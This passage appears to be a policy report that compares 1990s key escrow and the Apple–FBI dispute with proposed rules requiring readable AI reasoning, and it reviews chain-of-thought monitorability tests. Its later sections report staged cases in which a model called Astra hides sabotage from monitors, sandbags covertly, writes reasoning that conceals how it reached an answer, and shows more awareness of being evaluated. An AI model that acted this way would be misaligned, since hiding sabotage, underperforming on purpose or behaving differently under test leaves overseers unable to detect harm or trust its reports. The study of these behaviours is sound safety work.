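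On 16 February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing software for this phone that would turn off the erasure and the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple did not have to break the encryption, because without those protections the FBI could easily have guessed the passcode. Apple had designed its phones so that each attempt took about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

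The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple refused to comply, arguing that the software would endanger other customers, that forcing it to write code was compelled speech, and that Congress had declined to impose such a duty when it wrote CALEA. In a separate drugs case on 29 February, a judge in Brooklyn accepted much of the argument about CALEA. The California court never ruled. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone, and a week later the bureau had opened it.

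The Justice Department's internal watchdog later investigated whether FBI officials had misled Congress and the court by claiming to need Apple's help. In *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the inspector general concluded that they had not, since the bureau had no way into the phone when they made those statements. But it had not searched properly for one. The cryptography unit responsible had not asked outside suppliers for help. The head of the remote operations unit knew that one supplier was almost 90% of the way to a solution, but he began contacting suppliers only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before prosecutors went to court. He then asked that supplier to finish its solution. The FBI disputed that any of this had caused a delay and told the inspector general that the supplier had developed the technique on its own.

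Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that the head of the cryptography unit was keeping quiet about a way to unlock the phone to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden one. The unit's head admitted that he was frustrated that the case could not go ahead, and that he had asked his colleague why he had brought in the supplier. The digital rights group EFF took the findings as support for its suspicion that the FBI cared more about setting a legal precedent than about unlocking the phone, though they are stronger evidence about the unit's head than about the bureau as a whole.

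According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), the phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot. The FBI could not have known that beforehand. It unlocked the phone without Apple's help, but doing so took almost four months and, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein, $900,000. Few local police forces could spend that much on one phone.

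### How often encryption gets in the way

American courts publish yearly wiretap figures, which are the best long-running evidence of the problem. The table uses the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, its 2024 report, and the official 2015 counts in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps officials could not decrypt |
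|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

Between 2015 and 2025, the share of wiretaps in which officials met encryption they could not break rose from about one in 380 to more than one in four. The true share for 2025 is probably higher, because prosecutors had not filed usable data for 329 of that year's wiretaps. Among the rest, it was about 35%. Opponents can no longer reasonably call the problem tiny, as they could in 2015.

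The figures may also leave out many cases. Hess said in 2015 that agents did not pursue a wiretap if they expected the suspect to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). Authorised wiretaps have since fallen by 58%, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Much of the latest drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024, when it was clearing a backlog, and 416 in 2025.

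Even a perfect count of the cases in which police could not read a suspect's messages would not show how many investigations failed, because police may still get what they need from an informant, location records or a seized phone. Wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than the year before, although officials could read less of what they intercepted.

The evidence on locked phones is worse. In January 2018 FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous financial year, each tied to a specific suspect, victim or threat. That May the FBI admitted the number was wrong. It had combined three databases and counted some phones more than once (WLRN, 2018). The ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones while arguing for workarounds* reports an internal estimate of about 1,200, which would make Wray's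 figure more than six times too high. The FBI promised a corrected count but had still not published one by July 2024, according to Techdirt.

Even 1,200 locked phones could still mean many unsolved crimes. But the FBI had used the larger number to argue for a change in the law, and it had used the faulty counting method since April 2016, about two years before it admitted the error.

### Two attempts at common ground

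In 2018 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, tried to make the dispute easier to settle. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) does not recommend for or against exceptional access. The committee accepted that adding it always weakens security to some degree, and that leaving it out always hampers investigations to some degree. How much depends on the design and the case. It proposed eight questions for any policy:

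1. Would it give investigators readable data at the scale, speed and reliability they want?
2. How would it affect the security of the data or device, and cybersecurity in general?
3. How would it affect privacy, civil liberties and human rights?
4. What would it do to commerce, competitiveness and innovation?
5. What would it cost, and who would pay?
6. Does it fit existing law and other government priorities?
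7. How would other countries affect it, and how would it affect them?
8. Could anyone evaluate and oversee it effectively over time?

The committee admitted that much of the evidence needed to answer these questions did not exist. Nobody knew, for example, how many criminals would switch to illegal but unbreakable products, or how many foreign customers would stop buying American ones.

A year later, a working group of former officials, cryptographers, business representatives and civil rights advocates went further in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019). The group rejected two positions that the opposing sides often attributed to each other: that everyone should stop looking for ways to provide access, and that the police cannot protect the public without access to everything. It then divided the problem into parts.

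The group found no promising way to give police access to messages in transit. Modern apps use a new key for each message, so stealing one key does not expose the rest of a conversation. Storing all those keys in one place would undo that protection and create a huge target for attackers. The group advised against any policy change on messages in transit for now.

The group thought police access to data stored on phones was worth discussing further. A phone might contain its own recovery key, which police with a warrant could extract only if they physically had the phone. A thief who learned the technique could open stolen phones one at a time, but not millions of them over the internet. The group did not endorse any existing proposal, and its members disagreed about whether the law should require access at all.

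They did agree on principles for judging proposals. Access should solve a demonstrated police problem without worsening unequal treatment. The means of opening one phone should not work on others, and the system should not noticeably weaken security for the general public. Police should need legal authority, with limits on the crimes and searches that qualify. Each use should leave a record, the phone's owner should eventually be told, and the public should get regular reports. The group also wanted to test proposals against cases such as a foreign border officer who seizes a phone, a corrupt employee, or a suspect who disables the system before arrest.

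### The same questions for readable reasoning

Carnegie's advice to divide the problem suits legibility requirements because the answers differ so much from one requirement to another. Its principles apply almost unchanged to a duty to store reasoning traces. An investigator should need legal authority to read one customer's traces, should not gain access to anyone else's by doing so, and should leave a record. The group's preference for keys inside phones also suggests leaving traces with the companies or customers that produced them instead of in a government archive. A cap on opaque serial depth exposes nobody's data, so the questions about its effectiveness and commercial cost matter more.

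AI regulators can test whether access helps more easily than police can, because nobody can repeat a murder investigation with and without the victim's messages. Evaluators can stage the same act of sabotage many times and measure how much reading the AI's reasoning helps them catch it, as leading developers already do. Staged sabotage may not resemble real sabotage, but it is better evidence than the encryption debate has had.

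The San Bernardino case also suggests that regulators should find out what they can already learn from action logs and interpretability tools before claiming that they cannot oversee a model without readable reasoning. The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for readable reasoning on this point, because the traces helped explain the agents' motives as well as their actions.

Regulators will also need figures they can trust. The FBI wanted a new law, and it produced the count of locked phones that seemed to justify one. AI developers produce most of the published monitorability scores, and they have the opposite incentive, because legislatures have less reason to intervene if models look easy to monitor. In both cases, someone without a stake in the result should be able to check the figures.

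## Why the key escrow schemes of the 1990s failed

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with a court order listen in. Few people outside government wanted it, and by late 1997 the administration was giving up on both the chip and the schemes meant to replace it. Some causes of the failure were specific to Clipper, but others could defeat any law that requires a technology to stay open to inspection, including a law on AI reasoning.

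### How the Clipper chip would have worked

The administration thought it had three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered. It could do nothing and lose many wiretaps, promote weak encryption and expose honest people as well as criminals, or promote strong encryption and keep a spare key. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Vice President Al Gore liked the last option because it "elegantly addresses the issue". They attribute this account to Stewart Baker, then general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the chip.

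The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme in which customers would attach a fairly cheap device containing the chip to an ordinary telephone. The following February, the government's standards institute, NIST, issued the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), which set technical rules for federal agencies that wanted to use the chip. The Federal Register (1994) notice called the use of such devices "totally voluntary", so even federal agencies could decline.

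The chip scrambled calls with a secret cipher named Skipjack, whose keys were 80 binary digits (bits) long. The standard commercial cipher of the time, DES, had 56-bit keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million (2<sup>24</sup>) times as many possible keys. Each call used three keys. A *session key*, new for each call, encrypted the conversation. A *unit key*, different in every chip and fixed for its lifetime, protected the session key. A *family key*, the same in every chip, protected the information that police would need to identify the phone.

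When the factory programmed a chip, the government would split its unit key into two parts, each useless alone, and give one to the Commerce Department and the other to the Treasury. Suppose the key were the four-digit number 7306. The first part could be a random number, such as 2951, and the second the difference, 4355. Someone with only one part would still have to guess among all 10,000 possible keys, but adding the two parts would give the key. The real parts were long binary numbers, but the principle was the same.

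During each call, the chip also sent a "law enforcement access field". This contained the session key, encrypted with the unit key, and the chip's serial number. The family key encrypted the whole field. A wiretap would then have worked like this:

1. Police with a court order intercept a call and find that a Clipper chip has encrypted it.
2. They open the access field with the family key and read the serial number. The session key inside is still locked.
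3. They send the serial number and proof of the court order to both departments.
4. Each department releases its part of the unit key, and the police combine the two.
5. The unit key unlocks the session key, which decrypts both sides of the conversation.

The scheme had two benefits. Most telephone calls in 1993 were unencrypted, and a Clipper phone would have stopped an eavesdropper from tapping them with a pair of clips in the basement of a block of flats. Police would also have had to ask two departments for a key, leaving a record that might have discouraged illegal wiretaps. The National Research Council acknowledged both benefits, but pointed out that a phone with the same cipher and no escrow would be safer still.

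The safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. Police who had a phone's unit key could decrypt every call on that phone, including any old recordings. The administration planned equipment that would delete the key when the court order expired, but the interim system in use in early 1996 could not do this. Under the Justice Department's procedures, a breach of the rules would not be a ground for excluding the evidence in court. Treasury investigators sometimes carried out wiretaps themselves, even though the Treasury was supposed to guard half of each key.

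### A design that outsiders could not check

The government classified both the Skipjack cipher and the design of the Clipper chip. The White House said this secrecy protected the escrow system. Officials also did not want foreign adversaries to learn from a good cipher.

Keeping the Skipjack cipher secret went against a principle that cryptographers had followed since Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People trust a published cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. To make up for the secrecy, the White House invited a few outside experts with security clearances to examine Skipjack. They had limited time and resources, and reported finding no shortcut much faster than trying every key.

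The experts seem to have been right. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. But buyers in 1994 could not know that, and a good cipher did not guarantee a secure chip. The usual way to test an encryption product is to run the same text through an independent version of the cipher and compare the results. Because Skipjack was classified, buyers had no independent version to use. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who supported Clipper, told the National Research Council that the reviewers had made this comparison themselves. Buyers had to trust the reviewers, and they also had to trust that nobody at the factory had kept a secret list of unit keys.

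Keeping the cipher secret also made the scheme less practical. Engineers can usually work out what software does by taking it apart, so the cipher had to be built into hardware. Software companies objected that chips cost money, use power and take up space, and that they could not correct a faulty chip by sending customers a disk. One large company told the Council that most of its desktop computers had no slot for the Fortezza card, a related device that encrypted computer data.

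A legibility requirement raises the same question of whether outsiders can check it. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat Pachocki's calculation comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's, so the public was in much the same position as Clipper's buyers. Redwood Research's proposal to let evaluators verify such figures without seeing the design would be an improvement, but it resembles the Skipjack review, which was probably sound but persuaded few people.

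Kerckhoffs' principle suggests a better way to run monitorability tests. A regulator could publish the method, the scoring and the rules for choosing tasks, and keep only the current tasks secret, just as a cryptographer keeps only the key secret. Experts could then look for faults in the test without helping developers train for it.

### A feature that some users wanted to defeat

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat Clipper's escrow function while the encryption still worked. Baker later played this down, stressing in remarks quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015) that the attack took "considerable effort" and that Blaze had not questioned the security of the encryption. Both points are true, but a criminal who made the effort could have used the government's strong cipher without giving the police access.

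Jarvis and Martin doubt the common claim that Blaze's discovery finished Clipper, because the administration went on promoting escrow for about three years and none of the eleven participants they interviewed considered the finding decisive. The NSA even had Blaze assess a prototype of a later escrow device. The discovery may have mattered more as a warning about how hard it is to add access to a secure system. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which Blaze wrote with ten other specialists, blames Clipper's flaws on this difficulty rather than on incompetence, and describes the NSA as perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world.

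Most criminals would not have needed Blaze's expertise, because they could have bought a different phone. Officials admitted this, but they hoped to catch careless criminals, who would use whatever was cheap and convenient and forget that the police could listen. The argument had some force, since criminals have always said incriminating things on ordinary telephones that they knew the police could tap. But the plan would work only if Clipper became so common that people used it without thinking.

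The government could have made escrow compulsory, and civil liberties groups feared that it would. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI had argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not read. When asked in 1993 whether it might restrict stronger products, the White House called this "a fundamental policy question" and left it open. The administration later said it had no such plans, but the National Research Council noted that no administration could bind its successors and that a national escrow system would make a ban easier to introduce. The EFF (1994) accused the White House of pursuing "Cold War national security and law enforcement interests" at the expense of privacy. The people the police most wanted to hear would avoid a voluntary scheme, but making it compulsory would threaten everybody else.

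A developer might defeat a requirement for readable reasoning to get the savings that opaque reasoning offers, and a misaligned model might do so to avoid detection. A Clipper phone whose escrow had been defeated would still have worked perfectly for its owner, and the police would have discovered the problem only when they needed the conversation. An AI model could likewise go on answering questions and writing good code after overseers could no longer learn anything useful from its chain of thought. A law should therefore require regular tests in which someone tries to hide something.

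A law requiring readable reasoning would not have to be impossible to evade. The Council argued that defeating an escrow feature needed only to be harder than building an encryption system without one, because a determined criminal would then build their own system instead. A cap on opaque serial depth could meet a similar standard if breaking it secretly cost a developer more than obeying it. This would deter a company that wanted to save money, but not a model that had learned to write misleading text.

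### Few buyers and hostile manufacturers

AT&T put the Clipper chip into two of the four models of its telephone security device. One contained only Clipper, and the other also contained AT&T's own ciphers. The remaining two contained only AT&T's ciphers. When two devices connected, they used a cipher that both supported. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 devices, and the US government was the main buyer of the Clipper-only model. Private demand for escrow was smaller than the total suggests, because the total includes models with no escrow feature. AT&T's product literature did not feature the chip, so customers had to know to ask about it.

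The government was willing to use its own escrow scheme. The NSA sought 750,000 Fortezza cards, which used the same escrow arrangement, for a military messaging network. A government department has good reasons to want access to its employees' work, and the National Research Council saw few problems with agencies holding the keys to government data. Public comments on the proposed Clipper standard, however, were almost unanimously hostile, and the government adopted it anyway.

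People who wanted encryption without escrow already had alternatives. The most famous was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), Phil Zimmermann's free program for encrypting email and files. US Customs began investigating its export in 1993, and by the time prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, PGP had spread around the world. Yet most of the people Jarvis and Martin asked thought it had little influence on the policy. Denning said it had "no impact at all", and even supporters of encryption remembered it as far too hard for ordinary people to use. Baker said that the NSA was not very worried about amateur programs, which would probably contain mistakes it could exploit, and was more concerned about products from large companies.

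Those companies did more than PGP to defeat escrow. In June 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones on the world market. Microsoft and RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, argued that foreign customers would buy elsewhere if American officials could obtain the keys. Jarvis and Martin conclude that this argument was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's committee on encryption, told them that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that escrow could not work if companies did not want to build it.

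Not everyone Jarvis and Martin interviewed agreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave more weight to court rulings such as *Bernstein* and to public anger about privacy. Baker thought civil liberties groups would probably have lost on their own but were formidable in alliance with Silicon Valley. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed 11, who were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and in some cases defending their own records. Their accounts are good evidence of what worried policymakers but weaker evidence that foreign customers would have refused to buy, because, as Baker complained, nobody examined industry's claim very closely. He thought it might have been acceptable for each country to hold the keys for products sold there.

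### From key escrow to key recovery

In July 1994 Gore promised a more flexible system in a letter to Representative Maria Cantwell. It could run in software, would not depend on a classified cipher, and would let private companies hold the keys. The plan the administration published the following year allowed American companies to export products with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held the keys. The usual limit for exported mass-market software was about 40 bits.

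The November 1995 draft rules show how much the government wanted to control. A product could not encrypt anything until its key was in escrow. It also had to resist tampering and refuse to exchange encrypted data with products that had no working escrow feature. The US government, or a foreign government with a suitable agreement, would approve the escrow agents. The National Research Council asked why foreign customers would accept this if they could buy equally strong products without escrow.

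The 64-bit limit also puzzled people, because the length of a key should not matter to officials who can get a copy of it. Administration officials said they wanted another chance to read messages if someone bypassed software escrow. The government thus limited the strength of everyone's encryption partly because it doubted that its own access feature would last.

Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, tried a compromise in January 1996. The international edition of Lotus Notes, its email and document program, used 64-bit keys, but each encrypted message carried 24 bits of its key in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to find the other 40 bits by trial and error. A machine that could test a billion keys per second would need about 585 years to try every 64-bit key, but about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key. Foreign customers therefore got much better protection against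 everyone except the US government.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir had proposed a similar idea, "partial key escrow", in 1995. Unlike full escrow, it requires the authorities to do some work for each key, which makes it harder to read everyone's messages. But Lotus' version had no equivalent of Clipper's two departments. The NSA didn't need an outside agent to release anything, so only the law and its own rules would stop it from reading a message it had intercepted. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were among the program's users, which was the kind of publicity American software companies had feared.

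The White House tried again in July 1996. It now preferred the term "key recovery", and wanted trusted private companies to hold the keys. Officials also promoted the system as a service to customers, who might lose their own keys. In October, Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. They would have to renew their licences every six months and show progress each time.

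Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that month, and it eventually had more than fifty members. It was unclear how many of them meant to deliver key recovery, although the alliance looked like a success. Jim Bidzos, RSA's chief executive, wrote in *The New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help and others had simply not wanted to say no. Governments that now collect voluntary promises from AI companies could be making the same mistake if they count signatures instead of checking what the companies build.

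Hopes of an international system were also fading. France supported the American position in talks at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The OECD's 1997 policy paper did not endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected the idea outright that October.

Britain had at first sided with the United States. In March 1997 its Department of Trade and Industry proposed to license "trusted third parties", companies that would offer encryption services to the public and give the authorities access to keys under a warrant. Abelson and colleagues noted that these companies would have had only one hour to answer an official request. Ross Anderson, one of the group, had also found flaws in an escrow protocol the government was developing. The Labour government that took office in May backed away from the idea. In 2000 Parliament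 passed one law that barred ministers from using it to impose key escrow, and another that let the authorities order people to hand over keys they already held.

### The expert studies of 1996 and 1997

The National Research Council's committee included academics, people from industry and Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. It accepted that encryption would make some prosecutions much harder, but it wanted the government to encourage its wide use and advised against any law banning it within the United States. Herb Lin, who directed the study, told Nextgov that the idea was "to use market forces rather than fight them" (*NRC report urges shift in info security policies*, 1996).

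The committee did not reject escrow altogether. It recommended that the government try the technique on its own data and learn from the experience before promoting it to everyone else. The National Research Council gave four reasons for caution:

- Nobody had run escrow on a large scale, especially across borders, so policymakers would be relying on guesses.
- People with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to avoid it, so it might not solve the most serious crimes.
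- Technology was changing quickly, and imposing one solution could prevent better products from appearing.
- Nobody knew whether customers would accept escrow, or in what form. The committee considered this the most important reason.

All four apply fairly well to a law that fixes how AI models must reason, and the committee's remedy applies too. A government could require readable reasoning in the AI systems it buys for its own departments, measure the monitorability tax, and find out whether officials use what they can read. It would bear that tax itself, and it would have real figures to replace the guesses that Delaney and colleagues had to collect from researchers. The disadvantage is that this would take time. The committee could wait because few people yet used encryption, whereas readable reasoning is already in decline.

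Abelson and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion a year later. Leaving politics aside, they asked what any design would need to meet the government's stated requirements. Officials wanted access to stored files and live communications at any hour, within two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. They also wanted the system to cover most of the world's encrypted data.

Key escrow would have had to work on a daunting scale. More than 800 encryption products already existed, thousands of agents around the world might hold keys, and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone could ask for them. By 2000 there would be about 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys. For each request, an agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order and its expiry date, identify the right user and data, recover the key,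 send it securely and keep a record of everything, with little time to resolve any doubts.

Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. Suppose each of the 17,000 American agencies made one request a week, and escrow agents wrongly released a key only once in 10,000 requests. That would produce about 88 mistakes a year (17,000 × 52 ÷ 10,000), before counting foreign police or thieves who forged requests.

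Safeguards such as splitting keys between two agents, as Clipper did, would at least double the agents' costs. Agents would need trusted staff around the clock and would have to protect keys for years after their users had forgotten them. Abelson and colleagues thought the total could reach many billions of dollars but did not attempt a detailed estimate. Keeping keys would also destroy forward secrecy, the protection phones get by creating a new key for each call and erasing it afterwards.

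The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had industry funding, coordinated the study. The study assessed the most ambitious version of key recovery, and a system for one country's telephones would have been much smaller. Still, the study was hard to dismiss because it started from the government's requirements instead of a particular product. Even a cleverer design would have to check thousands of requests quickly.

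Some legibility requirements would have far more of key escrow's problems than others. A duty to store reasoning traces and hand them over on demand would share many of them, because reasoning models produce new traces with every use and many police forces might want to see those traces. A reporting duty or a cap on opaque serial depth would involve a few large developers and perhaps a few dozen models, and no official would have to decide within two hours whether a request was genuine.

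### The kind of recovery that companies wanted

One form of key recovery did well without government pressure. Many companies wanted a spare key to their encrypted files in case they lost access when an employee forgot a password, left or died. Banks had bought systems with this feature for years before Clipper. By 1996 Nortel was selling a product that let a network administrator open any user's encrypted files, even after the user had left. A business edition of PGP could also let an employer decrypt its employees' messages.

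Hardly anyone wanted key recovery for telephone calls. If two phones lose the key to a call, they can create a new one and carry on, so a spare copy is useful only to someone who wants to listen in. Officials who advertised key recovery as a service to customers were right about stored files, but Clipper was designed to encrypt calls.

Even for stored files, companies and governments wanted different systems. A company can usually recover a key locally, with approval during working hours from a manager who knows the employee, and it seldom needs to hide the recovery from the employee. Police wanted secret access through a distant agent at any time of day. Abelson and colleagues argued that such access would remove the best protection against misuse, an owner who notices that someone has asked for the key.

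The police still benefited from the key storage systems that companies built for their own use. The National Research Council predicted that investigators could get much of the stored data they needed by serving ordinary warrants and subpoenas on whoever held the keys. Microsoft, which stores recovery keys for its customers, is a modern example of such a key holder.

Similarly, a legibility requirement may be more likely to last if those who pay for readable reasoning also benefit from it. Developers currently gain something because they use chains of thought to improve their models. A bank that uses an AI agent to approve loans may also want a readable record in case a customer complains, and might pay for a model that provides one. A readable mode for high-stakes uses would suit such customers, much as spare keys suited companies that risked losing access to their encrypted files.

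Developers' interest in readable reasoning matches the public's less closely for the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, because the public would bear much of the harm. The match also weakens as opaque reasoning becomes cheaper or developers find other ways to correct their models. A developer might then keep its model's reasoning readable only because the law required it, and the government would have to check compliance as carefully as it would have had to check Clipper's users.

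## Can readable reasoning be measured and preserved?

A government that required readable reasoning would have to decide whether each model complied. Some published tests show fairly well whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour that evaluators have staged, but none can show that a model has written down everything that influenced it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models before their release, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

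### Scoring the text itself

The easiest test to run is whether a person could follow what the model wrote. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), divides this into two scores from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is how easily the user could follow the reasoning, and closely resembles Davies and Bearman's naturalness indicator. *Coverage* is how many of the necessary steps the text contains, judged by whether someone with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from it. A complete proof in a language the user can't read would get 0 for legibility but could still get 4 for coverage.

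Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the chains of thought. To test this grader, the team damaged good chains of thought. Garbling the words cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less. Removing steps lowered the coverage score, but the remaining text often still scored high on legibility.

The team then graded five models on hard problems, mostly in mathematics and science. They avoided easy problems, which a model might solve without writing out its reasoning and explain afterwards. They counted only correct answers, so that they would not mistake a model's confusion for concealment. Legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and coverage from 95.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

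A regulator could run this test on any model whose raw reasoning it could see. Because scores are so close to the maximum, the test would be more useful for detecting a sudden decline than for ranking models. It also does not measure faithfulness, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for testing models that are trying to evade a monitor.

### Catching staged misbehaviour

OpenAI's study of December 2025 measured detection more directly, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Evaluators already know the right answer, which they establish in one of three ways:

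- **Intervention.** They change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** They choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems, and ask which one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** They measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and ask whether the monitor can predict it.

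OpenAI combines the results into a score called g-mean², which is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases.

When misbehaviour is rare, even a monitor with a high score can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour and correctly clears 95% of harmless tasks, for a score of about 0.90. It checks 54,218 coding tasks, the number OpenAI used in one simulation of Astra's work. If 50 of those tasks involve serious misbehaviour, the monitor catches about 48 of them and raises about 2,700 false alarms. A legal standard should therefore set the two rates separately.

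Most of the models in the study were fairly easy to monitor, but monitorability scores were very low on one test of whether models were trying to please the user. A good average can therefore hide a kind of misbehaviour that monitors mostly miss.

The study also found two ways to make existing models easier to monitor. The first is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer, which could nearly match the performance of a larger model that reasoned briefly but used more computing power. The second is to ask a model follow-up questions about what it has done. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model produced while answering, rather than from the answer itself. An inspector could keep costs down by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

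In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still asking developers to create standard tests. Three months later Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for scoring it (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Outsiders can now repeat much of the testing on models whose reasoning they can see.

### Measuring what a model could hide

Two other measures concern a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. The first, opaque serial depth, is calculated from the model's design, so it does not depend on how the model behaves during a test. Pachocki made a claim of this kind when he said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

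But models can get much better at reasoning without text while their depth changes little. UK AISI measured the length of mathematics competition problems that a model could solve half the time without a chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, a more than eightfold increase. The institute thought this result might be inflated, so the real increase may be smaller. If Pachocki's statement covered both models, their depths could differ by at most a factor of four. A legal limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed both.

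The second measure is how well a model can control its chain of thought, and a low score is reassuring. Evaluators give the model an ordinary problem and a harmless instruction about its reasoning, such as to write it all in lower-case letters. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models struggled to follow these instructions.

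OpenAI's test suite pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions that a model must follow in its chain of thought, though the published results for Astra cover only the question-and-answer part. Longer text is harder to control, so evaluators compare reasoning of similar length. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In UK AISI's own test, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but both found a large increase from Sol to Astra.

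In one example, evaluators told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote a few sentences about a quiet, sunlit room and then gave the right answer. Its reasoning was readable but did not show how it had reached the answer.

A high control score is evidence of an ability that a model may never use to deceive anyone, so the score alone would be a poor reason to ban the model. It is a better reason to give less weight to what the model's chain of thought appears to show.

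### What monitors caught and missed in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra with monitors that saw only its chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or both. The table gives the main results for two of the three.

| What evaluators did | Monitor that saw only the reasoning | Monitor that saw reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Astra ordinary test tasks | Did worse than with Sol at most lengths | Generally did worse than with Sol |
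| Told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it | Missed much more than with Sol | Missed almost nothing |
| Told Astra to attack a forbidden system, and that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught fewer attacks than the 100% it caught without the warning | Caught every attack |
| Told Astra to answer questions badly and hide it | Caught under 11% of the deliberate errors | Caught almost none |

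On ordinary tasks, the monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but still much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning. Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap between the two models closed for longer chains. The gap remained in tests of destructive actions and in some health questions, where Astra gave reasons that sounded independent for answers the evaluators had influenced.

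Some of the differences between the two models came from faults in the tests. In one test, Astra's actions were easier to monitor only because it was worse than Sol at hiding forbidden material. In another, Sol lost points because the monitor mistook some of its innocent reasoning for cheating. In a third, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which actions needed the user's permission. OpenAI found these problems by examining individual cases. A regulator that relied on an average score would have missed them, so any official test would need people to review disputed results.

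The sabotage results support a requirement to monitor actions as well as reasoning. Even then, OpenAI's working system calls the security team only for the most serious alerts, and it sometimes ranked Astra's sabotage lower. A law that counted every alert as a success would include cases in which the security team was not called.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a harder problem because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an honest mistake. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. When evaluators also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but few of Astra's. The monitor in the table's last column, the first layer of OpenAI's general-purpose system, caught almost none from either model.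 OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

This matters to a regulator because a model could also sandbag on a monitorability test. Monitors caught less of Astra's cheating on a coding test when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but no more than usual when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. This is mildly reassuring, since a model would have to raise its score, not lower it, to game a legal minimum. A model could still behave unusually well whenever it suspected a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

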